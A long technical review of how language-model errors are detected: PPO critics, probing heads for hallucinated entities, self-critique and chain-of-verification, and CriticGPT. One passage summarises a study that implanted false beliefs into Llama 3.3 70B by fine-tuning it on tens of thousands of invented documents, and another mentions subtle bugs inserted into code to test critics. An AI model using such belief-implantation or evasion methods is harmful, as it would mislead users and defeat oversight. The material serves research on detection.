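A critic can locate an error only if its estimate falls when the error appears. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this. In one solution, the actor correctly reached the equation sin²x = 0 and then wrote "The only solution is x=0", which is false because the sine is also zero at every other multiple of π. The sampled value fell by 0.992, meaning that almost every continuation succeeded before the claim and almost none did after it, but the PPO critic's estimate rose by 0.036. In another solution, the sampled value rose by 0.430 across the correct step "Choose 2 of the remaining 4", but the critic's estimate fell.

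Wang and colleagues took 64 training problems and had the actor, Qwen3-8B-Base, write eight answers to each at five stages of training. They estimated the value at nine points in every answer, from 10% to 90% of the way through, by sampling 128 continuations from each point. Between neighboring points, the critic's estimate moved in the same direction as the sampled value 50.34% of the time at the first stage and 45.91% at the last, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

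The test is fairly coarse. Neighboring points are a tenth of an answer apart, which can be as much as 800 tokens, so a rise and a fall between them may cancel out. Sampling noise also pulls the agreement towards 50%, even for a perfect critic. The test leaves out intervals in which the sampled value did not change, which make up between a third and a half of the total for the PPO actor. It therefore does not measure how often the critic raises a false alarm by lowering its estimate where nothing has gone wrong.

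*Privy to the Foil* supports the same conclusion using a different measure. The correlation between changes in its PPO critic's estimates and changes in the sampled values was near zero. Yet at the last point measured, the same critic picked the better of two partial solutions about 78% of the time. The paper's own critic, which has privileged information, did so about 94% of the time, but its correlation with local changes was only about 0.2. It is evidently much easier for a critic to recognize late in a solution that it has gone wrong than to identify where it went wrong.

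### Adding up evidence in log-odds

A standard value network computes a fresh estimate at every token, and nothing in its design ties one estimate to the next. Wang and colleagues changed this with a construction based on log-odds. The log-odds of a probability V are log(V/(1 − V)), which is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. When the reward is 1 or 0, the value is the probability of success, and Bayes' rule gives the effect of writing token a in state s:

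log-odds V(s′) − log-odds V(s) = log( P(a | s, success) / P(a | s, failure) )

The right-hand side compares how often the token appears at that point in texts that later succeed with how often it appears in texts that fail. In the Curie example, the actor writes a wrong year 20% of the time, and the value is 0.70 before the year and 0.10 after a wrong one. A wrong year therefore appears in about 2.9% of the biographies that pass and 60% of those that fail. The ratio is 1/21, and its natural logarithm is −3.04. This lowers the log-odds from 0.85 to −2.20, which corresponds to a value of 0.10. The correct year adds 0.89 to the log-odds and raises the value to 0.85.

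The redesigned critic outputs one such contribution, f, at each position, and adds them up:

V(sₜ) = σ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₜ)

Here σ converts log-odds to a probability. A large negative contribution at a false claim lowers every later estimate unless later tokens offset it. Training compares each estimate with the final reward, using cross-entropy, a standard loss for predicted probabilities, instead of squared error. It therefore adjusts each contribution using the errors at every later position that depends on it. The critic still gets no labels for individual steps, and the contributions it learns are not guaranteed to match the true ratios.

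Wang and colleagues trained the new and standard critics on the same fixed actor. The new critic matched the direction of change 52.71% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 51.67% to 53.77%. The standard critic matched it 50.51% of the time, with an interval that includes 50%. Counting only changes larger than one standard error raised the figures to 53.94% and 51.19%, so sampling noise is unlikely to be the main reason for the low scores. The improvement looks real, but someone using the new critic to find mistakes would still get the direction of nearly half the changes wrong.

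### Why the actor improves anyway

The actor still benefited much from the new critic. Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 45.9% across seven mathematics benchmarks with it, compared with 37.5% after standard PPO and 38.5% after GRPO. The main reason is probably that the training method requires so little of the critic.

The main experiments used λ = 1, so each token's advantage was R − V(s) and the critic supplied only the baseline, where its errors add noise but no bias. The critic can supply a good baseline without identifying which sentence is false, because it mainly has to predict how likely the actor is to succeed, and that depends heavily on the problem's difficulty.

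In the same paper, switching the standard critic from squared error to cross-entropy improved the actor, even though the critic's agreement on direction barely changed, at 50.70%. At least part of the benefit from a better-trained critic therefore seems unrelated to locating errors.

Wang and colleagues also report that the new critic gets the sign of the advantage right 15 to 20 percentage points more often than the standard one. This measure can't show whether the new critic is better at finding mistakes. When the reward R is 1 or 0 and the estimate V(s) lies strictly between them, R − V(s) is positive throughout every successful text and negative throughout every failed one, wherever the mistake is. The new critic's estimates always lie in that range, while a standard critic's can fall outside it.

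Locating errors poorly still distorts the training signal. In the solution with the false claim about x, accurate values would have given the claim an advantage of about −1 and the text after it about 0. With the PPO critic's estimates, the claim received a slightly milder penalty than the text that followed. Training can work despite many such mistakes because it averages over a huge number of tokens, so even a slight tendency in the right direction can help if the errors are not systematic. Checking a single text doesn't benefit from this averaging. The new critic kept its lead when the researchers lowered λ to 0, where the actor learns from changes between segments, so its small gain in tracking those changes was probably useful too.

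### Using the critic only where it has been accurate

Wen and colleagues made a critic more useful by restricting when and how they used it. Their method, Actor-Critic with Action Chunking (AC2), scored 20.57% on 60 olympiad problems, compared with 18.50% for GRPO.

Wen and colleagues did not separately test their choice to query the critic with a prompt. The idea follows *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), in which an actor trained with a critic that generates its estimate as text eventually outperformed one trained with a standard value network.

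The selection of problems relies on the sampling test, which AC2 runs during training. From an unfinished proof the actor writes 16 continuations, and the critic's error is the distance between its estimate and their average score. AC2 relies on the critic for a problem once three conditions hold:

- the average error over all proofs sampled in the last five training steps is below 0.20;
- the latest error on that problem is below 0.18;
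- the actor has solved the problem at least once.

By step 200, about 70% of the sampled problems qualified. In a run without the check on individual problems, the score fell from 13.56% to 13.10% between steps 30 and 40, while a similar run with the check reached 15.33%. Only 18% of problems would have qualified at that point, so the critic was guiding the actor on many problems where it was still unreliable. The run without the check ended at step 40, too early to show where its score would have settled.

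The reference solution is an earlier proof by the actor that received at least six of seven points. Wen and colleagues scored about 1,500 unfinished proofs at each of four stages of training, with and without the reference in the prompt. The critic's average error was lower with the reference at all four stages. They report no training run without references, so it is unknown how much including them helps the actor.

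A version with 2,000-token passages stayed close to the 10,000-token version until step 50, when the two were at 16.03% and 16.41% respectively. The shorter version then peaked at 16.62% and fell to 13.57% by step 120. A longer passage plausibly gives the critic more to judge, but the shorter version also cut the stored proofs at different places, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

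Even this critic was imprecise. At step 80, Wen and colleagues tested it on 256 problems that had qualified, and its estimate for an unfinished proof was off by 0.211 on average. That is above the 0.18 limit for selection, perhaps because some problems had qualified through a lucky measurement. In groups where the critic scored all 16 continuations, the mean of its estimates was off by only 0.106. The advantages computed from its estimates had a correlation of 0.388 with those computed from the final scores. Even a perfect critic would not reach a correlation of 1, because chance affects how each proof ends.

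AC2's results are consistent with those on locating errors, because its critic has an easier task. The critic compares the end points of 16 long passages that start from the same place. If one contains a fatal mistake, a low estimate at the end is enough, even if the mistake is thousands of words back. The reward comes from another language model, which grades the training proofs without a reference solution, so the critic learns to predict that model's grades. The actor's gain was also limited, since AC2 and GRPO levelled off at about the same score when each method could submit the best of 16 proofs.

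### From mathematics to facts

All these measurements concern mathematics. No published study seems to have run the sampling test on factual prose, by cutting biographies before and after each claim and checking the continuations against an encyclopedia. The amount of checking required is a likely reason. Wang and colleagues scored 5.9 million continuations, which is feasible when a program can compare final answers but much harder when each text contains many claims to look up.

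Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *BRACE*, come closest in subject matter. They used PPO to train a model that answers factual questions using a search engine, and compared the critic's average estimate over a batch with the average reward. The gap was about 0.07 with their method and 0.08 to 0.10 with the alternatives. A small gap doesn't show that the critic can tell true answers from false ones, because a critic that gave every text the average reward would have no gap. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) recovers information about value from the actor's internal activations in several domains, but it also uses the result as a baseline.

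*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the closest attempt to use a value network on individual claims. In preliminary experiments, the PPO critic's estimate did not fall at an error that later led to a contradiction. It rose when the text verified a conclusion, but not at the earlier steps that led to it. The estimate seemed to depend on the kind of sentence. The evidence consists of two sample texts and concerns steps towards a final solution, so it gives no detection rate for factual claims.

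The paper attributes the failure to the critic's target, because the critic is trained to predict whether the whole solution will succeed rather than whether the current step is correct. That can only be part of the explanation, since if an error ruins the solution, as "The only solution is x=0" did, the true value falls at the error, and an accurate critic's estimate would fall too.

We can therefore only infer whether value networks would miss false dates as they miss false steps. There is good reason to expect them to do at least as badly, because a critic can't check a date from the text alone, as it could the solutions of sin²x = 0. But they might do better, because a biography is much shorter than an olympiad proof and value networks are more accurate near the start of a text. A wrong year is also a complete error as soon as it appears, while a bad step in a proof may cause problems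 only later.

The way the reward combines claims also limits how well a value network can reveal factual errors, however well it is trained. Suppose a biography contains 20 claims, the actor gets each one right 95% of the time, and the reward is 1 only if all are true. The value at the start is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. After the first false claim it is close to 0, so a second false claim can hardly lower it, and even a perfect value network would reveal only the first error. If the reward is instead the share of claims that are true, every false claim lowers the value, but only by about 0.05. In their test, Kazemnejad and colleagues would still have counted an estimate that was off by that much as correct.

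## Scoring heads trained on correctness labels

A value network has to work out from one score per text which claims made the difference. With a scoring head, researchers remove that difficulty by labeling the claims themselves. In its simplest form, the head computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the model's activations at one token and one layer, a list of a few thousand numbers. w holds one learned weight for each number, b is a constant, and σ again maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is high for false claims and low for correct ones. A value network usually ends in a very similar layer, so the main difference is the training labels.

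For trivia questions, a program can produce the labels by comparing the model's answers with a list of accepted ones. For running text, a person or a second language model with a search engine has to look up each claim. Random labeling mistakes partly average out over thousands of examples, but the head learns any consistent mistakes.

### Predicting whether a model can answer

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained a head to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. They had a model answer each question in TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, 30 times. If 20 answers were right, the question entered the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". The head gave its estimate at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything.

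P(IK) is therefore the value of the question when a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The head's task was easier than a PPO critic's because it was trained on 30 outcomes per question from a fixed actor and made only one estimate per question. Kadavath and colleagues also trained the whole model along with the head, so their results don't show how much a linear layer could extract from the original activations.

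The head for the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on new trivia questions. For example, the model correctly answered about 70% of the questions that the head rated at about 70%. The head's AUC was 0.864. AUC, also written AUROC, is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Here, a positive case is a question the model can usually answer, and a negative case is one it can't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

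The same head did less well on most other tasks. Its AUC was 0.928 on arithmetic, but 0.687 on writing Python functions, 0.624 on GSM8K and 0.606 on LAMBADA, where the model fills in a missing word in a passage. On LAMBADA it gave low scores to almost everything, and its mean squared error of 0.431 was worse than the 0.25 that a constant estimate of 50% would get. Training the head on all of these tasks except GSM8K raised its AUC to 0.853 on LAMBADA and 0.752 on GSM8K, so the training also helped somewhat on a task it did not include.

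A head could predict success by recognizing hard questions, without using anything specific to the model. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text. On the 650 questions that only model A answered correctly, A's head predicted an average 46% chance of success and B's predicted 41%. On the 826 that only B answered correctly, B's head predicted 48% and A's predicted 41%. The heads learned something about their own models, but the small gaps suggest that they relied mostly on the difficulty of the question.

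P(IK) can't catch a wrong date directly, because it gives every answer to a question the same score. If the model usually gets Curie's birth year right, P(IK) is high whether the model writes 1867 or 1876 this time.

### Finding invented names and dates in long texts

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained heads that score each token as the model writes it. They targeted invented entities, such as names, dates and citations, because these have clear boundaries in the text.

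To get labels, Obeso and colleagues had language models write long answers to factual prompts, including requests for biographies, legal analyses and references. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities, searched the web for evidence and marked each one as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. They counted the last two as hallucinated, so a true date that the search failed to find got the same label as an invented one.

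The researchers checked these labels in two ways. A human annotator who independently looked up 50 entities agreed with Claude on 84% of them. The researchers also planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The labeling process caught 80.6% of these errors but wrongly marked 15.8% of the unchanged entities as hallucinated. At those rates, if one entity in five were false, only about 56% of the entities labeled as hallucinated would be false. The test labels came from the same process, so the reported scores measure agreement with an imperfect validator. They understate a head's accuracy where the label errors are random and overstate it where the head has learned to reproduce those errors.

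An entity's label covers all its tokens, even though only the last digits of "born in 2002" may be wrong. Obeso and colleagues therefore used the highest token score within an entity as the entity's score. They trained the head to give every token in a false entity a high score at first, and later to give at least one a high score. They also trained a stronger version that adds small trainable components, called LoRA adapters, to the model's earlier layers. Unlike a linear head, these adapters can change what the model writes.

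They compared the heads with methods that measure the model's uncertainty and need no correctness labels. Perplexity measures how improbable the model found the tokens it wrote, and token entropy measures how widely it spread its probabilities over possible next tokens. Semantic entropy requires sampling several answers to the same question and grouping those that mean the same thing. If p(m) is the share of answers with meaning m, it is

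H = −Σ p(m) log p(m)

If ten sampled answers give ten different birth years, their entropy is log 10, or about 2.3, but if they all agree, it is 0, even if they are all wrong. Sampling the answers takes a lot of compute. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reduces the number of samples needed by 41% on average, and *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains linear heads to predict semantic entropy from the model's activations.

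The AUCs for Llama-3.3-70B were as follows. HealthBench, which consists of medical prompts, and MATH were not in the training data.

| Test set | Perplexity | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear head | Head with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long answers) | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
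| MATH (reasoning) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The advantage was less consistent with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Token entropy beat the linear head on TriviaQA, 0.94 to 0.92, and semantic entropy slightly beat it on MATH. But on long texts, the heads led by a wide margin for both models. Obeso and colleagues found similar results for LoRA heads on Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models.

At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the LoRA head for Llama-3.3-70B caught 72% of the hallucinated entities in LongFact, compared with 39% for semantic entropy. If 50 of 1,000 entities were false, the head would correctly flag 36 of them and wrongly flag 95 true ones, a precision of about 27%. Obeso and colleagues also had the system stop and decline to answer whenever a token's score passed a threshold. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, reducing wrong answers meaningfully also eliminated about half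 of the correct ones, and they consider the method too unreliable for production use.

Heads trained only on trivia answers stayed about 0.10 AUC behind heads trained on long texts when tested on long texts, even with more training examples. Heads trained on long texts came within 0.05 of the trivia-trained heads on trivia. Trivia labels are cheaper, but they are a poor substitute for long-text labels for checking biographies.

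An entity detector can also miss errors in which every entity is real. "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911" contains a real person, a real prize and a year in which she won a Nobel Prize, but her 1911 prize was for chemistry. Claude sometimes marked the whole phrase when it contained such an error, which gave the heads some training on these cases, but Obeso and colleagues did not target them.

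### Reading another model's text

A head normally needs access to the internal activations of the model that writes the text, which companies selling closed models don't provide. Developers can instead pass the finished text through a second, open model and read that model's activations. Obeso and colleagues tried every pairing of their five models, and the AUC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the result for a model judging its own text. Larger models made better detectors, although their adapters also had more parameters. Text from larger models was also harder to judge.

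The second model is a closed-book critic without access to the activations the first model had while writing. Its head must rely on how the second model processes the claim, including any relevant facts that model has learned, or on cues in the wording.

Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, looked for claims that a source document didn't support, rather than for factual errors. They ran each document and answer through one of seven open models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, and extracted 18 kinds of features. The most important was how much the model attended to the source. Several standard classifiers combined these features into one score, so the detector is more complex than a linear head. One feature is the output of a separate hallucination detector from Vectara, so the results don't come from activations alone.

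On RAGTruth, which contains answers by six language models to tasks with a source, the best AUC for each reading model was between 0.81 and 0.84. ReDeEP, an earlier method that reads the writing model's own activations, had an AUC of 0.73. The best F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was 0.717, almost the same as ReDeEP's 0.713. The smallest reading model did nearly as well as the largest, which makes sense if the task is mainly to compare an answer with a document and requires little stored knowledge.

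The detectors did worse on LLM-AggreFact, which Singh and colleagues kept out of training. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of errors caught and the share of correct claims passed, was 67% to 70%, compared with 75% for a dedicated fact-checking model. Singh and colleagues attribute the gap to document length, because they had cut training documents to 1,200 characters and those in LLM-AggreFact averaged about 3,000. For six to nine features, depending on the reading model, values associated with errors in training were associated with correct answers in LLM-AggreFact.

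*Grounding Probes* (2026) also applies heads on a second model to RAGTruth, and notes a limitation of most of this work. The training and test labels follow the same annotation convention, so a good score can't show whether the head tracks support from the source or that convention.

### Uncertainty and falsehood

A high score from a head may mean that the model had no firm basis for a claim, rather than that the claim is false. A model with no firm basis for an obscure person's birthday will usually get it wrong. But a model that has learned a common misconception can recall the false claim in the same way as a true one, so the head may give it a low score.

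In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) separated two kinds of error experimentally. They asked LLaMA-3-8B to complete 12,293 factual sentences, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". They then blocked the model's attention to the subject, here "Barack Obama", and measured how much its next-word predictions changed. If the predictions changed more for a wrong answer than they did on average for correct answers, they called the wrong answer an associated error, because the model had produced it from something it had learned about the subject. "Chicago" would be an example, since Obama's name often appears with that city. They found 1,406 associated errors and called the other 7,381 wrong answers unassociated.

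Each kind of error had its own heads, trained on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors and tested on new examples. The head that read the activations at the last token had an AUC of 0.93 for unassociated errors and 0.69 for associated ones. The probability of the answer, a simple uncertainty measure, had AUCs of 0.86 and 0.49. Mistral-7B showed the same pattern. The heads for associated errors were trained on that kind of error, so a lack of relevant examples doesn't explain their lower AUC.

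The way Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors may inflate the higher figures. Every unassociated error depends on the subject less than the average correct answer does, so a head could partly be detecting that difference. The sorting can't explain the low figures, because every associated error depends on the subject more than the average correct answer does, which should also make these errors easier to tell apart from correct answers.

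Associated errors were more common for well-known people, places and other subjects. For the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views, 14% of answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. For those with the fewest, the shares were 1% and 94%. A head that works well on biographies of obscure people may therefore miss a larger share of the errors about famous people. However, Cheang and colleagues tested only short completions by two fairly small models, so the size of this effect in long texts is unknown.

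A model can associate Obama with Chicago without having learned that he was born there. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested learned falsehoods more directly by teaching them to Llama 3.3 70B. For each false claim, such as that bakers bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F, they trained the model on 40,000 invented articles and other documents consistent with it. They then used linear heads to compare the model's activations on the false claim with those on true statements. The activations for implanted claims often resembled those for genuine knowledge. They remained distinguishable when the claim contradicted basic science, such as an inverse cube law of gravity, or when the model was only told the claim in its instructions. A head can thus detect that a statement conflicts with what the model has learned, but may not detect that what the model has learned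 is false.

A model can also be confident in a wrong answer even when it is able to give the right one. *HACK* (2025) examined wrong answers to questions the model could answer correctly in other circumstances. Between 9% and 43% of these errors came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that some of these confident errors occur consistently across settings. An uncertainty threshold would miss them, but a scoring head might still detect a trace of the correct answer in the activations.

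Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, retested 14 published methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations on two language models. They asked each question in many paraphrases and with varied instructions and sampling settings, to see whether the model ever answered correctly or said it was unsure. The detection methods gave higher scores to cases where the model expressed uncertainty than to confident errors. Users need the least help with the uncertain cases, because the answer already shows that the model is unsure.

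For confident errors that no rephrasing corrected, the model's activations were more informative than its output. This favors scoring heads over methods based on the model's answers. But Kim and colleagues group together all errors that persist under rephrasing, whether the model never learned the fact or learned a false one. The heads' advantage could therefore come mainly from facts the model never learned.

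Uncertainty can still help detect some misconceptions. *HalluScan* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.71 for semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular falsehoods. The tests used compact models that answered 93% of the questions wrongly, so the figure depends on how well the method ranked the few correct answers. Small models may also repeat a misconception less consistently than larger ones, which would make it easier to detect with semantic entropy.

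### Results on unfamiliar material

A head learns whatever separates correct from incorrect examples in its training data, and the features that separate them may change with the subject or the kind of text. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026), detectors that use selected individual neurons had an AUC of 0.783 in their training domain and 0.563 in other domains.

Detector performance drops most when moving from prepared examples to text that a model generates itself. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) finds that most of the signal in paired correct and hallucinated examples is a difference in average activations between the two groups. Detectors fitted to such pairs reached an AUC of up to 0.943. On model-generated text, the same direction had an AUC of 0.477, no better than chance, and was almost at right angles to the direction that separated errors in that text.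 This is a serious problem for evaluations with planted errors. The proxy detectors also had AUCs above 0.997 on HaluEval, where the errors are substituted entities, but scored far lower on naturally occurring errors in RAGTruth.

Other changes matter less. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) finds that heads trained on simple statements still work when "and" or "or" joins two of them, though less well with "or". In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), a head trained on plain statements was tested on the same kind of statement in a chat format, and it kept an AUC of 0.92 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.99 for a smaller Qwen model. The paper cautions that such heads may track how coherent or likely a statement is. If so, they could transfer well between formats and still score a plausible falsehood highly.

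The heads that Obeso and colleagues trained on entities also worked on medical answers and mathematics, so a head can work outside its training domain. The training data covered many subjects and consisted of text the models had written themselves, which probably helped. A linear head needs few examples, so developers can easily refit it for a new domain, but someone still has to check claims from that domain to provide the labels.

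## Tests of critics that rely on what the model remembers

A text critic can work without labeled claims. For example, a user can give a language model a biography of Marie Curie, ask what is wrong with it, and get an objection to her birth year. A closed-book critic's objections may be wrong, and researchers need labels only to measure how often they are.

### How researchers test a text critic

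Researchers usually test a critic by collecting texts whose errors they already know and asking it to list the problems in each. They compare its objections with the known errors to measure its sensitivity and false-alarm rate.

Some test sets contain errors that models made on their own and people later found, while others contain errors that people planted. Researchers can also turn multiple-choice questions into statements. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) does this with four-option academic questions. Each question yields one true statement and three false ones, so a critic that called everything false would be right 75% of the time.

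Sensitivity also depends on how hard the errors are to spot. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested models on faulty legal citations, a task that involves comparing a claim with a source. All the models caught most of the easy errors, but on the hard ones in court opinions their sensitivity ranged from 36.5% to 60.6%. No model combined high sensitivity with few false alarms on the hard cases.

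The scoring rule can matter even more. Suppose a biography makes 20 claims, one of them false, and the critic objects to one claim at random. The critic's sensitivity is 100% if any objection to the faulty biography counts as a detection, but only 5% if the objection has to be to the false claim.

### Early tests on summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models both to summarize some aspect of a passage and to criticize such summaries. The critic saw the passage but couldn't look anything up, so the test measured faithfulness to a source more than knowledge of the world. Most of the critic's objections were about things the summary left out.

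To create known errors, the researchers had people write misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was meant to be hard to detect. Other people then reviewed the summaries, either alone or while shown eight of the model's critiques. Reviewers found the intended flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without them, each with a standard error of about 5 points. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the reviewers' objections valid with the critiques and 73% without them, so the critiques helped reviewers find more of the flaws without noticeably raising the share of invalid objections.

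These figures are for human reviewers working with a critic. The reviewers could ignore its bad suggestions, so the critic's own precision was probably lower. The critic had to produce a critique even for a perfect summary, so a false-alarm rate for the critiques would be meaningless. A separate yes-or-no score estimated whether a summary had any flaw.

Saunders and colleagues compared that score with the written critiques. Larger models were better at criticizing their own summaries, but their critiques lagged behind their yes-or-no judgments, and the gap did not clearly narrow with model size. A model may therefore have information about a flaw that its written critique leaves out. This is one reason to expect a scoring head to catch some errors that a text critic built on the same model would miss.

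### Asking a model to review its own answers

If a model can find its own mistakes, reviewing its answers should raise its score. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this by having models answer a question, review their answer and write feedback, then answer again with the feedback in view. They used GSM8K, the multiple-choice CommonSenseQA, and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The models answered HotpotQA from memory.

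The table gives the percentage of correct answers. In the last column, the researchers used the answer key to stop the review as soon as an answer was right, so the model revised only wrong answers.

| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Revising only wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |
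| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

Without the answer key, no review raised a score above that of the first answer. Huang and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 did so badly on CommonSenseQA because the wrong options are often related to the question, and a request to look for problems pushes the model to switch answers. They also tried three review prompts on GPT-4-Turbo, and all three lowered its scores. The HotpotQA set had only 100 questions, so GPT-4's fall from 49% to 43% could be due to chance.

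A falling score doesn't necessarily mean the critic is useless. Let a be the share of first answers that are correct, c the share of wrong answers that the review turns into right ones, and d the share of right answers that it turns into wrong ones. The change in accuracy is

(1 − a) · c − a · d

and it is positive only if c/d is greater than a/(1 − a). For GPT-4 on GSM8K, that ratio is 0.955/0.045, or about 21. The review would have to repair wrong answers at 21 times the rate at which it spoiled right ones, which even a fairly good critic might not manage. The HotpotQA result is more telling. Half of GPT-4's first answers were wrong, so the review only had to repair wrong answers slightly more often than it spoiled right ones, and it still brought no gain.

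Before-and-after scores also combine two abilities: noticing a mistake and finding the right answer. The last column of the table shows how hard the second is. On HotpotQA, GPT-4 corrected only 10 of its 51 wrong answers, even though the procedure singled them out for revision, and GPT-3.5 corrected 3 of 74. These experiments didn't test whether a model that lacks a fact, and so can't supply it, could still use its review to identify answers to withhold.

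A model can also get more out of its memory by answering several times. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 criticize each other's answers to GSM8K over two rounds. This took nine responses per question and gave 83.0% accuracy, while a majority vote over nine separate answers gave 88.2%. This is consistent with the experiment by Kalai and colleagues in which abstaining when two answers disagreed removed about two thirds of GPT-5's errors.

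Other researchers had reported large gains from self-review. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed this work up to May 2024 and found that many of the experiments were designed in ways that favored self-review. Some used the correct answers during the review, as in the last column of the table. Others gave the model a poor prompt for its first answer and a better one for the review, so part of the gain came from the better instructions. Still others let the model search the web only during the review, even though it could have searched before answering.

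After setting these studies aside, Kamoi and colleagues concluded that no major work showed a model improving its best first answers through prompted self-criticism on general tasks. Models could usually revise an answer well when given reliable feedback, so the weak point was writing the feedback. The survey recommends measuring error detection directly instead of inferring it from the final score. It also lists conditions under which self-correction works, such as having reliable outside tools or training on large sets of example feedback, often more than 100,000 items.

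All the models in this debate are several generations old, and current ones may well review their answers better. But current models also make fewer mistakes, which makes the break-even condition stricter. At 98% accuracy, a review has to repair wrong answers at 49 times the rate at which it spoils right ones just to break even.

### Checking a draft one question at a time

The survey's main exception among tasks that depend on recall is an answer that splits into separate parts. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, developed a method for such answers:

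1. The model writes a draft.
2. It writes questions that would test the facts in the draft.
3. It answers those questions from memory.
4. It rewrites the draft in light of the answers.

In one example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. When asked separately where she was born, it correctly answered Chicago. The model had the fact in memory but didn't recall it when writing the list.

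The main experiments used Llama 65B, an open model from Meta. When the model listed people from a given profession and city, only about 17% of the names were correct, but it answered about 70% of the individual check questions correctly.

In the "joint" version, the model writes the check questions and answers in one go with the draft in view, so it can repeat a mistake from the draft. In the "factored" version, it answers each question in a separate prompt that doesn't contain the draft. A further version adds an explicit step that compares each answer with the draft.

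Dhuliawala and colleagues tested these versions on biographies. A language model using retrieved documents estimated what share of the facts in each biography were supported. The last two columns below come from multiplying that share by the average number of facts.

| Method | Share supported | Facts per biography | Supported facts | Unsupported facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 55.9% | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
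| Joint | 60.8% | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Factored | 63.7% | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Factored with comparison | 71.4% | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

The last version cut the number of unsupported facts by about half and the number of supported facts by only about 5%. These are net changes, because the rewriting may also add facts. The comparison step seems to help mostly by keeping supported facts, since the factored version, which lacks this step, lost about 20% of them.

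A version that answers all the check questions together, but without the draft in view, raised the share of correct names on the lists of people from 17% to 36%. The average number of wrong names per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, and the average number of correct ones fell from 0.59 to 0.38. If the rewriting added no names, it removed 77% of the wrong names (the sensitivity) and 36% of the correct ones (the false-alarm rate). About 92% of the deleted names were wrong, mainly because so few of the names in the drafts were correct. In a text with 50 false claims out of 1,000, a critic with the same rates would catch about 38 errors and reject about 338 true claims, so only 10% of the claims it rejected would be false.

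The wording of the check questions also mattered. On a harder list task, 22% of the names were correct with open questions such as "Where was she born?", compared with 19% with yes-or-no questions. In examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with the claim in a yes-or-no question whether or not it was true. Asking "When was Marie Curie born?" would probably be safer than asking "Was Marie Curie born in 1876?"

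The method works on errors that the model makes while writing a long text but wouldn't make if asked directly. It doesn't help if the model's direct answer is wrong in the same way. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that without external data the method may confirm incorrect answers, especially in specialized fields such as engineering.

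### CriticGPT

Most of the critics described so far followed a prompt or learned from human examples. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train a critic at OpenAI. CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, reads a programming question and an answer, quotes passages from the code and explains what is wrong with them. The text critic was the actor in this training run, because it was rewarded for the critiques it wrote. The reward came from a model that predicted human ratings.

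People judge criticism poorly when they don't know where the errors are, so the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each bug. The contractors had access to a critic and were asked to choose bugs that it missed in at least one of three attempts. They then rated several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew the bug, they agreed with each other more often about which critique was better. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests.

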